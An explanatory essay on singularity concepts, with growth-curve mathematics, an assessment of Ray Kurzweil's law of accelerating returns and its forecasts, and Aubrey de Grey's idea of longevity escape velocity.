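# Technological escape velocity and the mundane singularity

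## What the terms mean and how growth can accelerate

Technological escape velocity, the mundane singularity and the intelligence explosion are thresholds in technological progress after which change would become much faster or very hard to stop. Technological escape velocity is the point at which technical improvement outpaces whatever holds it back, so that gains sustain themselves. The mundane singularity, a phrase from the technology blogger Brian Wang, is a very large rise in wealth, health and capability produced by ordinary technologies together, without superhuman AI. The intelligence explosion is a loop in which machines design better machines, and each round improves their ability to carry out the next.

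"Escape velocity" comes from physics, where it is the speed an unpowered object needs to leave a planet and never fall back. Writers apply the phrase loosely to technology, without an agreed definition. It has an exact meaning in discussions of ageing, where longevity escape velocity is the rate of medical progress at which a person's remaining life expectancy stops shrinking as the person grows older. Wang's "mundane singularity" is defined mostly by what it excludes, which is superhuman AI and molecular nanotechnology, machinery that would build objects by placing individual atoms or molecules. Superhuman AI is more advanced than artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities.

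### A word with many meanings

These phrases draw on an older term, "singularity", which in futurist writing means a hoped-for or feared point at which technological change becomes so fast or so deep that past experience no longer guides forecasts. The earliest known example is in *John von Neumann* (1958), the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's memoir of a friend who had died the year before. Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life could not go on as people had known it. Later writers often attribute the phrase to von Neumann, as the essay *Is This the Singularity?* does, but the wording is Ulam's, from a single sentence that paraphrases the conversation and doesn't mention thinking machines. The phrase also had a technical meaning for the two mathematicians,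 since an essential singularity in complex analysis is a point near which a function takes almost every possible value.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, connected the idea of a singularity to thinking machines. His 1993 essay first popularized the idea, according to *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026). Vinge expected machines more intelligent than humans to drive progress to "a point where our models must be discarded". Jack Clark, a cofounder of the AI company Anthropic, quotes that line with approval in *Import AI 477* (2026). Physicists use the word in a similar way, for the place at the centre of a black hole where the equations for the curvature of spacetime stop making sense.

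By 2007 the word "singularity" covered several incompatible ideas. In a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that year, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, sorted them into three schools, each with a modest "core" claim and a bolder "strong" one.

Accelerating change, which Yudkowsky associates with the futurist Ray Kurzweil, is the idea that new technology speeds up the development of more technology, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change lies ahead. In the strong version, change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so forecasters can predict with fair precision when future inventions will arrive.

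Vinge's event horizon school holds that human brains have produced all progress so far, so once technology improves on them, the future will differ in kind from anything before. Its strong claim is that nobody can predict such a future at all, because predicting what a smarter mind will do requires being just as smart. For example, a person could know where the chess computer Deep Blue would move only if they played at its level.

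The intelligence explosion school goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good. Its core claim is that minds able to improve minds create a feedback loop. The strong version holds that each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and that the process reaches superintelligence before it meets physical limits.

Yudkowsky argued that the core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to contradict one another. For example, someone might describe the year 2099 by extending Moore's law, the long-running doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. That person denies both that the future is unpredictable and that progress will speed up once faster minds do the research. The strong event horizon claim looks like the weakest, because people can sometimes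 predict an outcome without predicting the steps that lead to it. A spectator who could not predict any of Deep Blue's moves could still predict that it would beat nearly anyone.

A longer inventory comes from Anders Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, who found nine meanings in the literature:

- accelerating change
- self-improving technology
- an intelligence explosion
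- the emergence of superintelligence
- a prediction horizon
- a phase transition to new forms of organisation
- a complexity disaster, in which growing interconnection raises both payoffs and instability until a crisis comes
- an inflexion point
- infinite progress

Sandberg's major groupings are accelerating change, the prediction horizon and the intelligence explosion leading to superintelligence, which are Yudkowsky's schools under slightly different names. In the inflexion point sense, growth follows an S-shaped curve and the singularity is the moment when growth stops accelerating and begins to slow, which is nearly the opposite of the popular idea. Yudkowsky had no use for this sense because nothing follows from the definition. Few if any people find infinite progress in finite time plausible, but Sandberg complains that many dismiss the whole subject as unphysical because they take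 "singularity" to mean that.

Usage has not settled since. In 2026 Elon Musk, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and the founders of the payments company Stripe all announced that the singularity had begun, though Stripe's founders, as Kahn notes, also called the term "fuzzy and perhaps overworked". Clark told the International Monetary Fund the same thing in October, meaning that AI had begun to speed up science as a whole to a pace that people struggle to follow. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) explained Altman's claim differently, as technology gaining the ability to improve itself. Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, object that the term has one precise meaning, Vinge's, which requires machine intelligence to exceed human intelligence and to improve itself repeatedly. They are wrong about how the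 term is used, because Ulam's sentence fits neither condition, but a definition with conditions is useful because people can check whether they are met.

### Three shapes of growth

Much of the disagreement comes down to the shape of a curve, and one equation produces the main candidates:

dA/dt = cA^p

Here A is the level of technology, t is time in years, dA/dt is the speed at which A rises, and c sets the overall pace. The exponent p measures how strongly existing technology helps to produce more of it. When p is 1, doubling A doubles the speed of advance. When p is less than 1, doubling A less than doubles the speed, perhaps because researchers make the easy discoveries first. When p is greater than 1, doubling A more than doubles the speed. This is a great simplification, because no single number captures technology and c bundles together everything else that affects research, including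 how many people do it.

Let A start at 1 and let c be 0.05 a year, so that growth begins at 5 percent a year for any p.

With p = 0.5, the solution is A = (1 + 0.025t)^2. Technology improves without limit, but its percentage growth rate falls from 5 percent at the start to 2.5 percent after 40 years. The first doubling takes about 17 years and the next about 23.

With p = 1, the solution is the ordinary exponential, A = e^(0.05t). Growth stays at 5 percent a year, so A doubles about every 14 years.

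With p = 1.5, the solution is A = 1/(1 − 0.025t)^2, and the percentage growth rate rises over time, reaching 10 percent in year 20, 20 percent in year 30, and 50 percent in year 36. The first doubling takes about 12 years, the next about 8, and the one after that about 6. Because each doubling takes roughly 71 percent as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into a finite time, just as a half plus a quarter plus an eighth and so on adds up to one. Here they add up to 40 years, at which point A becomes infinite.

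| Year | A with p = 0.5 | A with p = 1 | A with p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 30 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 36 | 3.6 | 6.0 | 100 |
| 39 | 3.9 | 7.0 | 1,600 |
| 40 | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |

For the first decade the columns are hard to tell apart, which is one reason why arguments from recent data so seldom settle anything.

Economists call growth explosive, or superexponential, when its percentage rate keeps rising. Such growth need not reach infinity at a finite date. In Sandberg's example, dX/dt = (1 + log X)X, the percentage rate rises exponentially but X is finite at every date. If the logarithm is squared, X reaches infinity at a finite date. Sandberg's most solid finding, from a review of many such models, is that even small increasing returns can produce radical growth. The same is true of the earlier equation with parameters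 c and p, but the growth can take a long time to become radical. When p is greater than 1, X reaches infinity after 1/(c(p − 1)) years, which is 40 years when p is 1.5, 200 years when p is 1.1, and 2,000 years when p is 1.01. Mathematically explosive growth can therefore look like plain exponential growth for many generations.

### Where the model fails

Energy, materials or the time experiments take would limit a real process before year 40. The equation has no term for any of these, so its infinity marks where the model fails. Sandberg compares it with the infinities in Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity, which physicists take as signs of where those theories stop applying, not as reasons to discard them.

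World population is one test of this kind of explosive growth curve. The physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted one, with p close to 2, to past population figures and calculated that the population would become infinite around Friday, 13 November 2026. *Time* reported in 1960 that von Foerster did not really believe this. The curve fit the data then available well, but population later departed from it. Sandberg puts the departure after 1970. *End of the world in 2026?* puts it after about 2000 and attributes it to the model's lack of any resource limit.

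The economists Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen, whose work Sandberg discusses, accept only exponential growth (p = 1). They rule out any p above 1 because infinite knowledge in finite time is impossible, and any p below 1 because such a curve, run backwards, reaches zero knowledge at a definite date in the past. (In the worked example with p = 0.5, that date is 40 years before the start.) Sandberg replies that their argument requires a very abstract model to hold for all time, and that there is no need to require this. The reply seems right, because a curve with p = 1.5 could describe thirty years of history accurately and be useful for that period even if it then broke down.

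Modellers can also include the limit in the equation. In the logistic model, growth starts out exponential and then levels off as it nears a ceiling. Far below the ceiling, the logistic and exponential curves are almost the same, so an observer who has seen only the early growth cannot tell which curve it follows.

### What a threshold has to cross

The difference between these shapes matters because much talk of a singularity appeals to exponential growth, and steady exponential growth has no special moment. If we wait 50 years on the p = 1 curve and call the level reached by then 1, the curve from that point on is the same as it was from the start. People at any date on it see a flat past and a steep future. The "knee" they point to on a chart moves when someone rescales the axis.

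Sam Altman's remarks in a July 2026 interview show the difficulty. He said of the singularity, "This is the moment", but according to The Indian Express' *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism*, he also described AI as advancing along an exponential curve with no single tipping point. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, contrasts this gradual version with Kurzweil's unmistakable break and notes that, in Altman's version, each new capability could count as another sign that the singularity has arrived. On that reading, no observation could count against the claim that it has.

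Anyone who describes a threshold must therefore say what crosses what. One growing quantity may overtake another. In the simplest case Sandberg considers, human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises linearly. The crossing may matter enormously even though neither accelerates. Escape velocity is also a crossing of this kind, because a rate of improvement overtakes a rate of decline.

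The law of growth itself may also change. The exponent p might rise above 1 when machines take over research that people used to do, or c might jump while growth stays exponential. The economist Robin Hanson interpreted the history of the world economy as a series of such jumps in c. In the figures Sandberg reports, output doubled every 224,000 years in the hunting era, every 909 years under farming and every 6.3 years under industry. The growth rate was roughly steady within each era and changed quickly between them. A single hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity in finite time, fitted Hanson's data worse.

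Wang's mundane singularity has a less definite threshold than the intelligence explosion, because it depends on a very large gain and someone has to decide how large. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) puts the threshold for the intelligence explosion at full recursive self-improvement, when AI can repeatedly help to build more powerful successors with minimal human guidance. The industry had not reached that point in August 2026, because people still chose the research goals, validated the results and oversaw the computing infrastructure that training requires.

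## Kurzweil's case that progress speeds itself up

Ray Kurzweil argues that progress was speeding itself up long before AI could help build its successors. Kurzweil is an American inventor who did early work on speech recognition and on machines that read printed text aloud. He recalls in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) that he began studying technological trends to time his products, because he had noticed that most inventions fail from bad timing rather than bad engineering. He developed this work into a general theory, which *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) applies to everything from the first living cells to the stock market.

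### One S-curve after another

The law starts from a feedback loop in which each stage of evolution produces methods that serve as tools in the next, so the next stage takes less time. Kurzweil applies this to biological evolution as well as technology. DNA gave living things a way to record successful designs, and much later engineers used computers to design better computers. In a second loop, people spend more on improving a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, which raises the rate of exponential growth itself.

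No single technology can improve exponentially forever, but Kurzweil's theory doesn't depend on one doing so. Each method follows an S-curve, which flattens as engineers exhaust what the method can do. A different method then takes over and begins its own S-curve from a higher starting level. Kurzweil calls this switch a paradigm shift. Joined end to end, the S-curves form something close to an exponential.

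Kurzweil's main evidence is computing. He plotted how much computing speed $1,000 would buy, in constant dollars, for 49 calculators and computers built across the twentieth century. These machines used five successive technologies: electromechanical parts, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law describes only integrated circuits. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and about every year by 2001. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over.

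In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that his law of accelerating returns covered all technology. A Cato Institute review of his 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, describes the law as the claim that information technologies get exponentially better and cheaper. This narrower claim is much easier to defend, because falling computing prices don't show that other things, such as houses, will get cheaper too.

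### The model behind the curve

The 2001 essay includes a small mathematical model. V is the computing power that a fixed sum buys, and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil makes two assumptions, with constants a and b:

V = aW

dW/dt = bV

Computing power is proportional to knowledge (W), and knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power. Combining these relationships gives dW/dt = abW, which is ordinary exponential growth (the earlier growth equation with p = 1).

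Since his data showed doubling times getting shorter, Kurzweil added a third quantity, N, the amount people spend on computing, and assumed that it grows exponentially at some rate g. Knowledge now grows with the total amount of computation, N times V:

dW/dt = abN₀e^(gt)W

The percentage growth rate of W is abN₀e^(gt), which itself grows exponentially. The solution is a double exponential:

W = W₀ exp[(abN₀/g)(e^(gt) − 1)]

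The assumptions lead to a double exponential, although the formula printed in the essay has the square of time in the exponent, which gives a slower curve. Double-exponential growth is explosive in the economists' sense, but W is finite at every date. Kurzweil accepts this, and by "singularity" he means a period of extremely steep growth rather than a mathematical infinity.

The second assumption is doubtful because it leaves out human researchers and implies that the thousandth improvement to a computer takes no more computation, relative to its effect, than the first. Growth economists dispute the latter. The assumption about spending also has a limit, because computing budgets can outgrow the rest of the economy only until they have absorbed most of it. After that, N can grow no faster than the economy.

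Kurzweil also fitted a formula to his 49 machines. The base-10 logarithm of calculations per second for $1,000 is 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11. Working it through gives these values:

| Year | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | 1 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 billion | 1.2 years |
| 2023 | about 10^16 | 11 months |
| 2049 | about 10^26 | 8 months |

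The last two rows explain two of his dates. Kurzweil estimated the brain's capacity as 100 billion neurons, times 1,000 connections each, times 200 calculations a second per connection, or 2 × 10^16 calculations a second. On the curve, $1,000 buys that capacity around 2023 and the capacity of 10 billion brains around 2049. The brain estimate is rough, but the curve is so steep that if the brain needs a thousand times more computation, the date slips by only about nine years. Kurzweil said such hardware would be necessary but not sufficient for human-level intelligence. He thought the software would most plausibly come from scanning the brain and copying its methods.

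### Twenty thousand years of progress

Kurzweil's best-known number comes from his simpler claim that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade. By 2100 the rate would be 2^10, or 1,024, times the rate in 2000. Counting each decade at the rate reached by its end gives the century 10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years of progress at the rate of 2000. (If the rate rises smoothly through each decade, the total is nearer 14,800.) The same arithmetic run backwards gives the twentieth century about 20 years of progress, which is how Kurzweil arrives at a thousandfold difference between the two centuries.

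In the 2005 book he put it another way: the world would make another 20 years of progress by 2014, and the same again in the seven years after that. The historian Michael Bess, in *Appendix L: Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, objects that this reasoning soon becomes absurd. He would be right if every 20-year portion took half as long as the one before, because 14 + 7 + 3.5 and so on add up to 28 years from 2000, and progress would be infinite in 2028. But if the rate doubles each decade, the portions take roughly 13 years, 7, 4.5, 3.4 and 2.8, and their total grows without limit, so progress never becomes infinite.

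A more serious difficulty is that nobody can measure a year of progress directly, the way anyone can check how many calculations $1,000 buys. Kurzweil measures progress by how quickly one major innovation follows another, so the figure of 20,000 years depends on someone's list of major innovations.

### 2029, 2045 and the merger

In his 2005 book, Kurzweil expected computers to pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s. In that test, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person through conversation. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes a stronger version of the forecast, that by 2029 an AI will "do everything that any human being can do". The difference affects how the forecast should be scored, because a machine could hold a convincing conversation and still be unable to run a laboratory or repair a roof.

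The second date, 2045, is when Kurzweil predicts the singularity, with people having multiplied their intelligence by merging with machines. *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes him as expecting a billionfold gain. The New Republic's *The Prophet* reports that his 2024 book keeps the date but gives the gain as "many millions-fold".

Kurzweil argues that people who want to keep up with computers will have to merge with them by adding machinery to their own thinking. The number of connections in a brain is more or less fixed, while computing power keeps growing, and a machine that has learned French can copy the skill to another machine in seconds. In 2001 and 2005 he imagined nanobots, robots the size of blood cells or smaller, travelling through the brain's capillaries and exchanging signals with neurons. In the 2024 version, quoted in Publishers Weekly's review of *The Singularity Is Nearer*,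 brain-computer interfaces extend the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, with virtual neurons in the cloud. Kurzweil regards the result as a continuation of human civilisation, and he expects even its wholly artificial minds to count as human.

Kurzweil's singularity differs from Vinge's, in which minds smarter than ours break the pattern of history. *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity*, a 2002 mailing-list post, complains that in Kurzweil's picture superhuman AI merely keeps his curves "exactly on track". The complaint is fair, since Kurzweil describes machines redesigning themselves ever faster in his 2005 book and adds that his formula for accelerating paradigm shifts predicts exactly this. Yet he also imagines a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than today's and thinking a thousand times faster. It would be a strange coincidence if the doubling time stayed the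 same after they arrived.

### Is any point on the curve special?

Steady exponential growth has no special moment, and Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, used this to argue against Kurzweil in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, part of his online book The Technium. Kelly examined a chart in which Kurzweil plotted milestones from the origin of life to the World Wide Web. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each milestone happened, the vertical axis shows the time until the next one, and both scales are logarithmic. The points lie close to a straight line that stops some decades short of the present. When the blogger Kevin Drum extended the line, it showed the singularity already happening. Kelly added that Benjamin Franklin could have drawn the same chart in 1800 and concluded that the singularity was happening then.

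Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, called Drum's extension invalid because an axis that measures the logarithm of time before the present can't extend into the future. He is right, but the same axis is a problem for his own chart. A straight line at that angle means that the gap between milestones shrinks in proportion to the time remaining until "now", and reaches zero at whatever date the person drawing the chart calls "now". This is hyperbolic rather than exponential growth, and its infinity comes from the choice of axis. The chart therefore can't help to date anything, and Kurzweil says in the reply that it was only meant to show that paradigm shifts have accelerated.

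Kurzweil has a better answer to the main objection, that an exponential looks the same everywhere. He concedes this but points out that its consequences change as it grows. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 computers to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later the internet grew from 10 million to 80 million. The curve looked the same on a logarithmic chart, but this time the growth changed ordinary life. The world's population had hardly changed in the meantime, so the network had become large relative to it.

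The same reasoning gives the singularity a threshold. Unenhanced humans think at a roughly constant speed, so a rate of change that keeps rising must eventually exceed what they can follow. The threshold is the point where the curve crosses this human limit, so it is consistent with Kelly's observation that the curve itself has no special point.

But the date of the crossing depends on how high the human limit is, which Kurzweil never measures. Different people lose track at different times, and most of us already rely on specialists to follow most fields. People who had merged with machines might never lose track, and Kurzweil accepts this too, since he describes the break in history as one that unenhanced people would perceive. Kelly doubts that even unenhanced people would notice it. He imagines one caveman trying to persuade the others, in words, that they have all started talking. In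 an unsigned reply to comments on a 2026 republication of the essay, a writer who appears to be Kelly accepts that society could go through an abrupt transition "any day now" without an intelligence explosion, and admits he had conflated the two ideas.

### Who chose the milestones?

Progress has no unit of measurement, so a sceptic can suspect that Kurzweil picked events to fit the line. A critic in *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil*, published by the Kurzweil Library, objects that Kurzweil put the Cambrian explosion, the burst of new animal body plans more than 500 million years ago, on the same curve as modern inventions "as if these were all of a kind".

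Kurzweil defends his case in the 2005 book by arguing that other people's lists produce the same line. He combined fifteen of them, from sources including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. The physicist Theodore Modis then grouped the overlapping events into 28 milestones, which still showed the acceleration.

This answers the charge that Kurzweil chose the events himself, but it doesn't remove a bias that all the compilers share. They looked back from about the same time, with far better records of recent centuries and more interest in them. Kurzweil's own chart counts the personal computer and the World Wide Web as separate milestones 14 years apart. A historian in the year 3000 might well treat them as one event, much as the same chart has a single entry for "writing, wheel". Some of the acceleration is surely real, because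 the twentieth century brought more technical change than a thousand years of the Stone Age, but the lists can't show how much.

Modis, whose milestones Kurzweil relied on, rejects his conclusion. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis argues that natural growth which looks exponential always turns out to be an S-curve. If the "knee" that Kurzweil sees is where the S-curve starts to fall below the exponential, the growth still to come is only about ten times the growth so far. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* answers this type of argument by pointing out that knowing every exponential eventually flattens doesn't tell anyone when. Modis's factor of ten also depends on there being a single S-curve. By Kurzweil's formula, computing per dollar improved by a factor of more than 100 trillion in the twentieth century, across five methods. But Kurzweil can't show that a sixth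 method must arrive on time because five others did.

### The growth that didn't come

The economy is a cleaner test, because statisticians measure it without relying on anyone's list of milestones. Kurzweil invited this test when he wrote in his 2005 book that the law "is fundamentally an economic theory".

In 2001 Kurzweil believed that US labour productivity (output per hour or per worker) was reaching the steep part of its curve. It had grown by 1.6 percent a year until 1994 and by 2.4 percent a year after that. He thought policymakers were wrong to treat 3.5 percent a year as the fastest the economy could safely grow. He predicted that recessions would be shallow and short, and that the underlying growth rate would "double approximately every decade". He calculated that share prices would triple if investors understood this.

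The economist Arnold Kling (2005), in *Kurzweilomics*, worked out what this meant for living standards. Kling started from productivity growth of 3.5 percent a year between 1995 and 2005 and doubled the rate each decade, to 7 percent until 2015 and 14 percent from then until 2025. Productivity would then grow about 7.3-fold over the two decades (1.07^10 × 1.14^10). Average income would rise from $35,000 a person to more than $250,000 at 2005 prices, and the national debt would look trivial. Kling himself inferred the doubling rule for productivity from Kurzweil's claim about innovation, though it is close to what Kurzweil had written about growth in 2001.

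Nothing like this happened. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, checked the record in *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026). Between 2002 and 2024, real US GDP grew by more than 3.5 percent in only two years, 2004 and 2021, and the 2021 growth was a rebound from the pandemic. The recession that began in late 2007 was the deepest since the Great Depression. GDP growth differs from productivity growth, but the difference hardly matters here. For productivity to rise by 14 percent a year while GDP rose by 3.5 percent, Americans would have had to cut their working hours by about 9 percent every year. FAI puts real GDP per person at about $44,000 in 2005 and $70,000 now. Those figures seem to mix price bases in a way that exaggerates growth, but even so they imply that GDP per person grew by a factor of 1.6, compared with 7 in Kling's arithmetic. Growth exceeded 3.5 percent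 in most of the quarters reported for 2025, but a few strong quarters are common in ordinary business cycles.

In his 2024 book, Kurzweil acknowledged that measured productivity growth had slowed since the 1990s, but argued that the statistics miss most of what information technology provides. The computer he used as a student cost $3.1 million in 1963, all of which counted towards GDP. A smartphone is hundreds of thousands of times more powerful but adds only a few hundred dollars. By valuing people's time, he estimated that social media was worth over $1 trillion a year to American users, compared with $36.1 billion in advertising revenue.

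He is right that GDP leaves out some benefits, but they are far too small to make the forecast correct. A trillion dollars was about 5 percent of US output at the time, and the forecast would need uncounted benefits more than three times as large as the whole measured economy. The method also overstates the benefits, because it counts every hour on social media as a gain, though people had free entertainment before and would have spent many of those hours on it.

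Barkley Rosser, an economist commenting on Kling's blog post at Econlib (2005), had already suggested a simpler explanation. Patenting had been accelerating for decades while productivity growth changed little, as one would expect if each new round of research yields less than the last. Innovation would then have to speed up just to hold growth steady, so computing could follow Kurzweil's curve for a century without economic growth accelerating.

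### How the forecasts have turned out

A single score for Kurzweil's forecasts would not be very informative, because it would depend on how generously the scorer interpreted the vague ones and would combine subjects in which his accuracy has varied greatly.

Outside AI, Kurzweil's record is poor. In 2001 he expected that by 2010 glasses and contact lenses would write images directly onto the retina and computers would disappear as separate objects. In *The Singularity*, a talk from about the same time, he said that within a decade life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year. James Watson, a discoverer of the structure of DNA, had predicted that in 50 years people would take drugs that let them eat freely without gaining weight. In his 2005 book, Kurzweil said this would take only five to ten years, through drugs that stop fat cells from storing fat. Very effective weight-loss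 drugs arrived in the early 2020s, well before Watson's date but well after Kurzweil's, and they work mainly by reducing appetite. Kurzweil also expected the 2020s to bring nanotechnology that could make almost any physical product from cheap raw materials, but nobody is close to this with most of the decade gone.

His AI forecasts have been much more accurate. In 2001 he forecast that computers would learn to read and understand text during the 2010s and would then work through the world's literature. Language models, trained on enormous amounts of text, do roughly this, and they came into wide use only a few years later than he expected. He was less accurate about how AI would be developed. He thought that copying the brain was the most compelling way to get the software, and in 2005 he expected a detailed understanding of every brain region within two decades. Neuroscientists still don't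 have one, and AI advanced without it. This suggests that the useful part of his forecast was the growth of computing power, and that he didn't need to be right about how people would use it.

As of late 2026, his date of 2029 looks reasonable, which few experts would have said in 2005. Kurzweil wrote in the 2024 book that chatbots had already passed the Turing test as people once understood it. The blogger Christopher Wink notes that Kurzweil also has a bet that an AI will pass a stricter version by 2029. In January 2026, FAI cited one forecast of fully automated AI coders by 2031 and another of "strong" AGI by 2033, and reported that some of its own scholars already counted existing systems as AGI under looser definitions. AI has moved quickly since then, and Kurzweil may be a little early or about right on intellectual work. "Everything that any human being can do" is a harder standard,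 since it includes physical work.

The forecast for 2045 requires both capable AI and machinery that can connect safely with enormous numbers of neurons in healthy people. That machinery depends on the kind of progress in medicine and miniature engineering that Kurzweil has repeatedly expected too soon. Winning his bet in 2029 would therefore be good evidence about AI but rather weak evidence about the merger.

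## Escape velocity as improvement that outpaces decline

Much of what Kurzweil expects from medicine depends on one threshold, longevity escape velocity. It is more exact than his singularity because it compares two rates that statisticians already measure. The broader phrase "technological escape velocity" is much looser and can mean at least three things.

"Escape velocity" most often means that treatments improve faster than bodies deteriorate. Kurzweil uses the phrase this way, as do Aubrey de Grey, the gerontologist who brought it into the study of ageing, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

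"Escape velocity" can also mean progress that funds or speeds up further progress. Aubrey de Grey described such a process in *The Unmasking of True Human Nature* (2009), though he used the term only for longevity. He expected superintelligent computers to advance every other technology, molecular machines to outperform enzymes as medicine, and the defeat of ageing to make society more ambitious about everything else. Whether research can sustain such a loop is a question for growth economics.

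The phrase is also used loosely for rapid advance. The venture capital firm Bessemer titled a 2024 conversation with Kurzweil *AI escape velocity*, but the conversation ranges over chips, startups and medicine, and the title doesn't make clear what AI would be escaping from. Conversely, Amor Mundi's *Aubrey de Grey, Technological Immortalism, and the Idea of a Longevity Singularity* (2008) applied the word "singularity" to life extension.

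### Two rates that cancel

De Grey first used "escape velocity" in print in 2002 and explained it properly in *Escape Velocity* (2004). He wrote that across the ages at which most people die, the risk of dying rises by about 10 percent with each year of age. If medicine cut the death rate at every age by 10 percent a year, the two changes would cancel, and people would grow older without becoming more likely to die. He called this rate of improvement "actuarial escape velocity".

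A short formula describes the race, with both rates compounding continuously:

h(t) = h₀e^((g − r)t)

Here h₀ is a person's yearly risk of dying at the start, and h(t) is the risk t years later. The rate at which risk rises with age is g, about 10 percent a year, and the rate at which medicine lowers it is r. For a group of people in their early sixties in a rich country, h₀ is typically 1 percent.

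| Yearly fall in death rates | Yearly risk after 20 years | Time until half have died |
|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | 7.4 percent | 21 years |
| 2 percent | 5.0 percent | 23 years |
| 5 percent | 2.7 percent | 30 years |
| 10 percent | 1.0 percent | 69 years |
| 12 percent | 0.7 percent | never |

Ordinary medical progress, at 2 percent a year, gives this group only a couple of extra years. Most of the benefit comes when the rate of progress is close to the threshold. At exactly 10 percent, each person's yearly risk of death stays at 1 percent, so they live another 100 years on average.

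The "never" in the last row is the mathematical counterpart of a rocket escaping. When r is greater than g, the risks over all future years add up to a finite total, h₀/(r − g), which is 0.5 here. The chance of surviving all of them is e^(−0.5), or 61 percent. That figure is not believable, because it requires medicine to keep reducing deaths from car crashes and murder towards zero, but the calculation does show a sharp threshold. At 10 percent a year, someone in this group has about 1 chance in 8,000 of living another 900 years, and at 11 percent the chance is better than 1 in 3.

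This sharpness explains de Grey's best-known claim, that the first person to reach 1,000 is probably only five to ten years younger than the first to reach 150. Under a sustained 10 percent fall, each person's risk stays where it was when the fall began. An 80-year-old with a yearly risk of 5 percent would live about 20 more years on average. A 50-year-old would start with a twentieth of that risk and could expect to live 400 more. De Grey's gap is much narrower than 30 years because he compares the luckiest people in a very large population, but the reason for it is the same. People who get the treatments just in time spend many years frail, while slightly younger people never become frail.

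### A year gained for every year lived

In Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), Kurzweil said that a person uses up a year of life every year but currently gets about four months back from scientific progress. The person reaches the threshold when they get back a full twelve months each year, because their remaining life expectancy then stops falling.

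In an idealised case, this matches de Grey's test. If death rates at every age fall by 10 percent in a year, a 61-year-old next year faces the same risk of death as a 60-year-old does now. Each level of risk arrives a year later in life, and life expectancy at birth rises by about a year.

In practice the two tests can give different results, because life expectancy at birth averages over every age. Preventing an infant's death adds perhaps eighty years of life to the total but does nothing for a 70-year-old. Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas (2025), in *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains*, give an example in which people born in 1902 lived 1.08 years longer on average than people born in 1901. That gain appears to meet Kurzweil's test for escape velocity, but 0.40 of those years came from fewer deaths before age five and only 0.20 came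 from ages above 60.

A single good year proves little anyway. American life expectancy rose by 1.1 years in 2022, mainly because fewer people were dying of covid.

The calculation also overstates how much remaining life expectancy falls with each year of age. Official life expectancy assumes that people live their whole lives at this year's death rates. De Grey points out that someone who has already reached a given age can expect to live longer than that figure suggests, partly because they have outlived others and partly because death rates keep falling. In the worked example with no medical progress, people with a 1 percent risk of dying within the year have 20.1 years left on average. Those who survive the year have 19.4 years left, a loss of about 0.7 or 0.8 of a year. The gap between this loss and a full year is small at 60 and larger at 90.

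Death rates among older people are therefore the better measure of whether escape velocity has arrived. If those rates fell by 10 percent a year for five years, they would end up about 40 percent lower at each age, a drop that any national statistics office would detect.

### Repair, and why the required pace might fall

De Grey thought the threshold was within reach because he planned to repair the damage of ageing instead of slowing it down. Other gerontologists were looking for drugs that imitate the effects of a very low-calorie diet, which extends life in rodents and dogs, and some hoped to extend human life by 20 percent. De Grey expected less from this approach, arguing that longer-lived species gain proportionally less from calorie restriction. He sorted the damage into seven categories and proposed to remove it through a programme named Strategies for Engineered Negligible Senescence,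 or SENS. A body maintained this way would resemble a vintage car that still runs well after a century.

The repairs would be imperfect, though. De Grey (2007), in *Bootstrapping Our Way to an Ageless Future*, divides damage into "easy" kinds, which the first treatments can remove, and "difficult" kinds, which they can't. If those treatments make a 60-year-old biologically 40, then twenty years later, at 80, the patient is biologically 60 again, but has 20 years of easy damage and 80 years of difficult damage. The same treatments might take off only ten years this time and less the next, so unless they improve, they soon fail to hold off ageing.

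The patient survives because researchers can improve the treatments during the 20-year wait. De Grey illustrates this with mice. If a treatment tripled the one year of life that a two-year-old mouse has left, scientists would have only two years to invent something better, and they would almost certainly fail. Humans age so slowly that the same relative gain would give researchers decades. De Grey concludes that it would be harder to double a middle-aged person's remaining life than a mouse's, but much easier to multiply it by ten or thirty.

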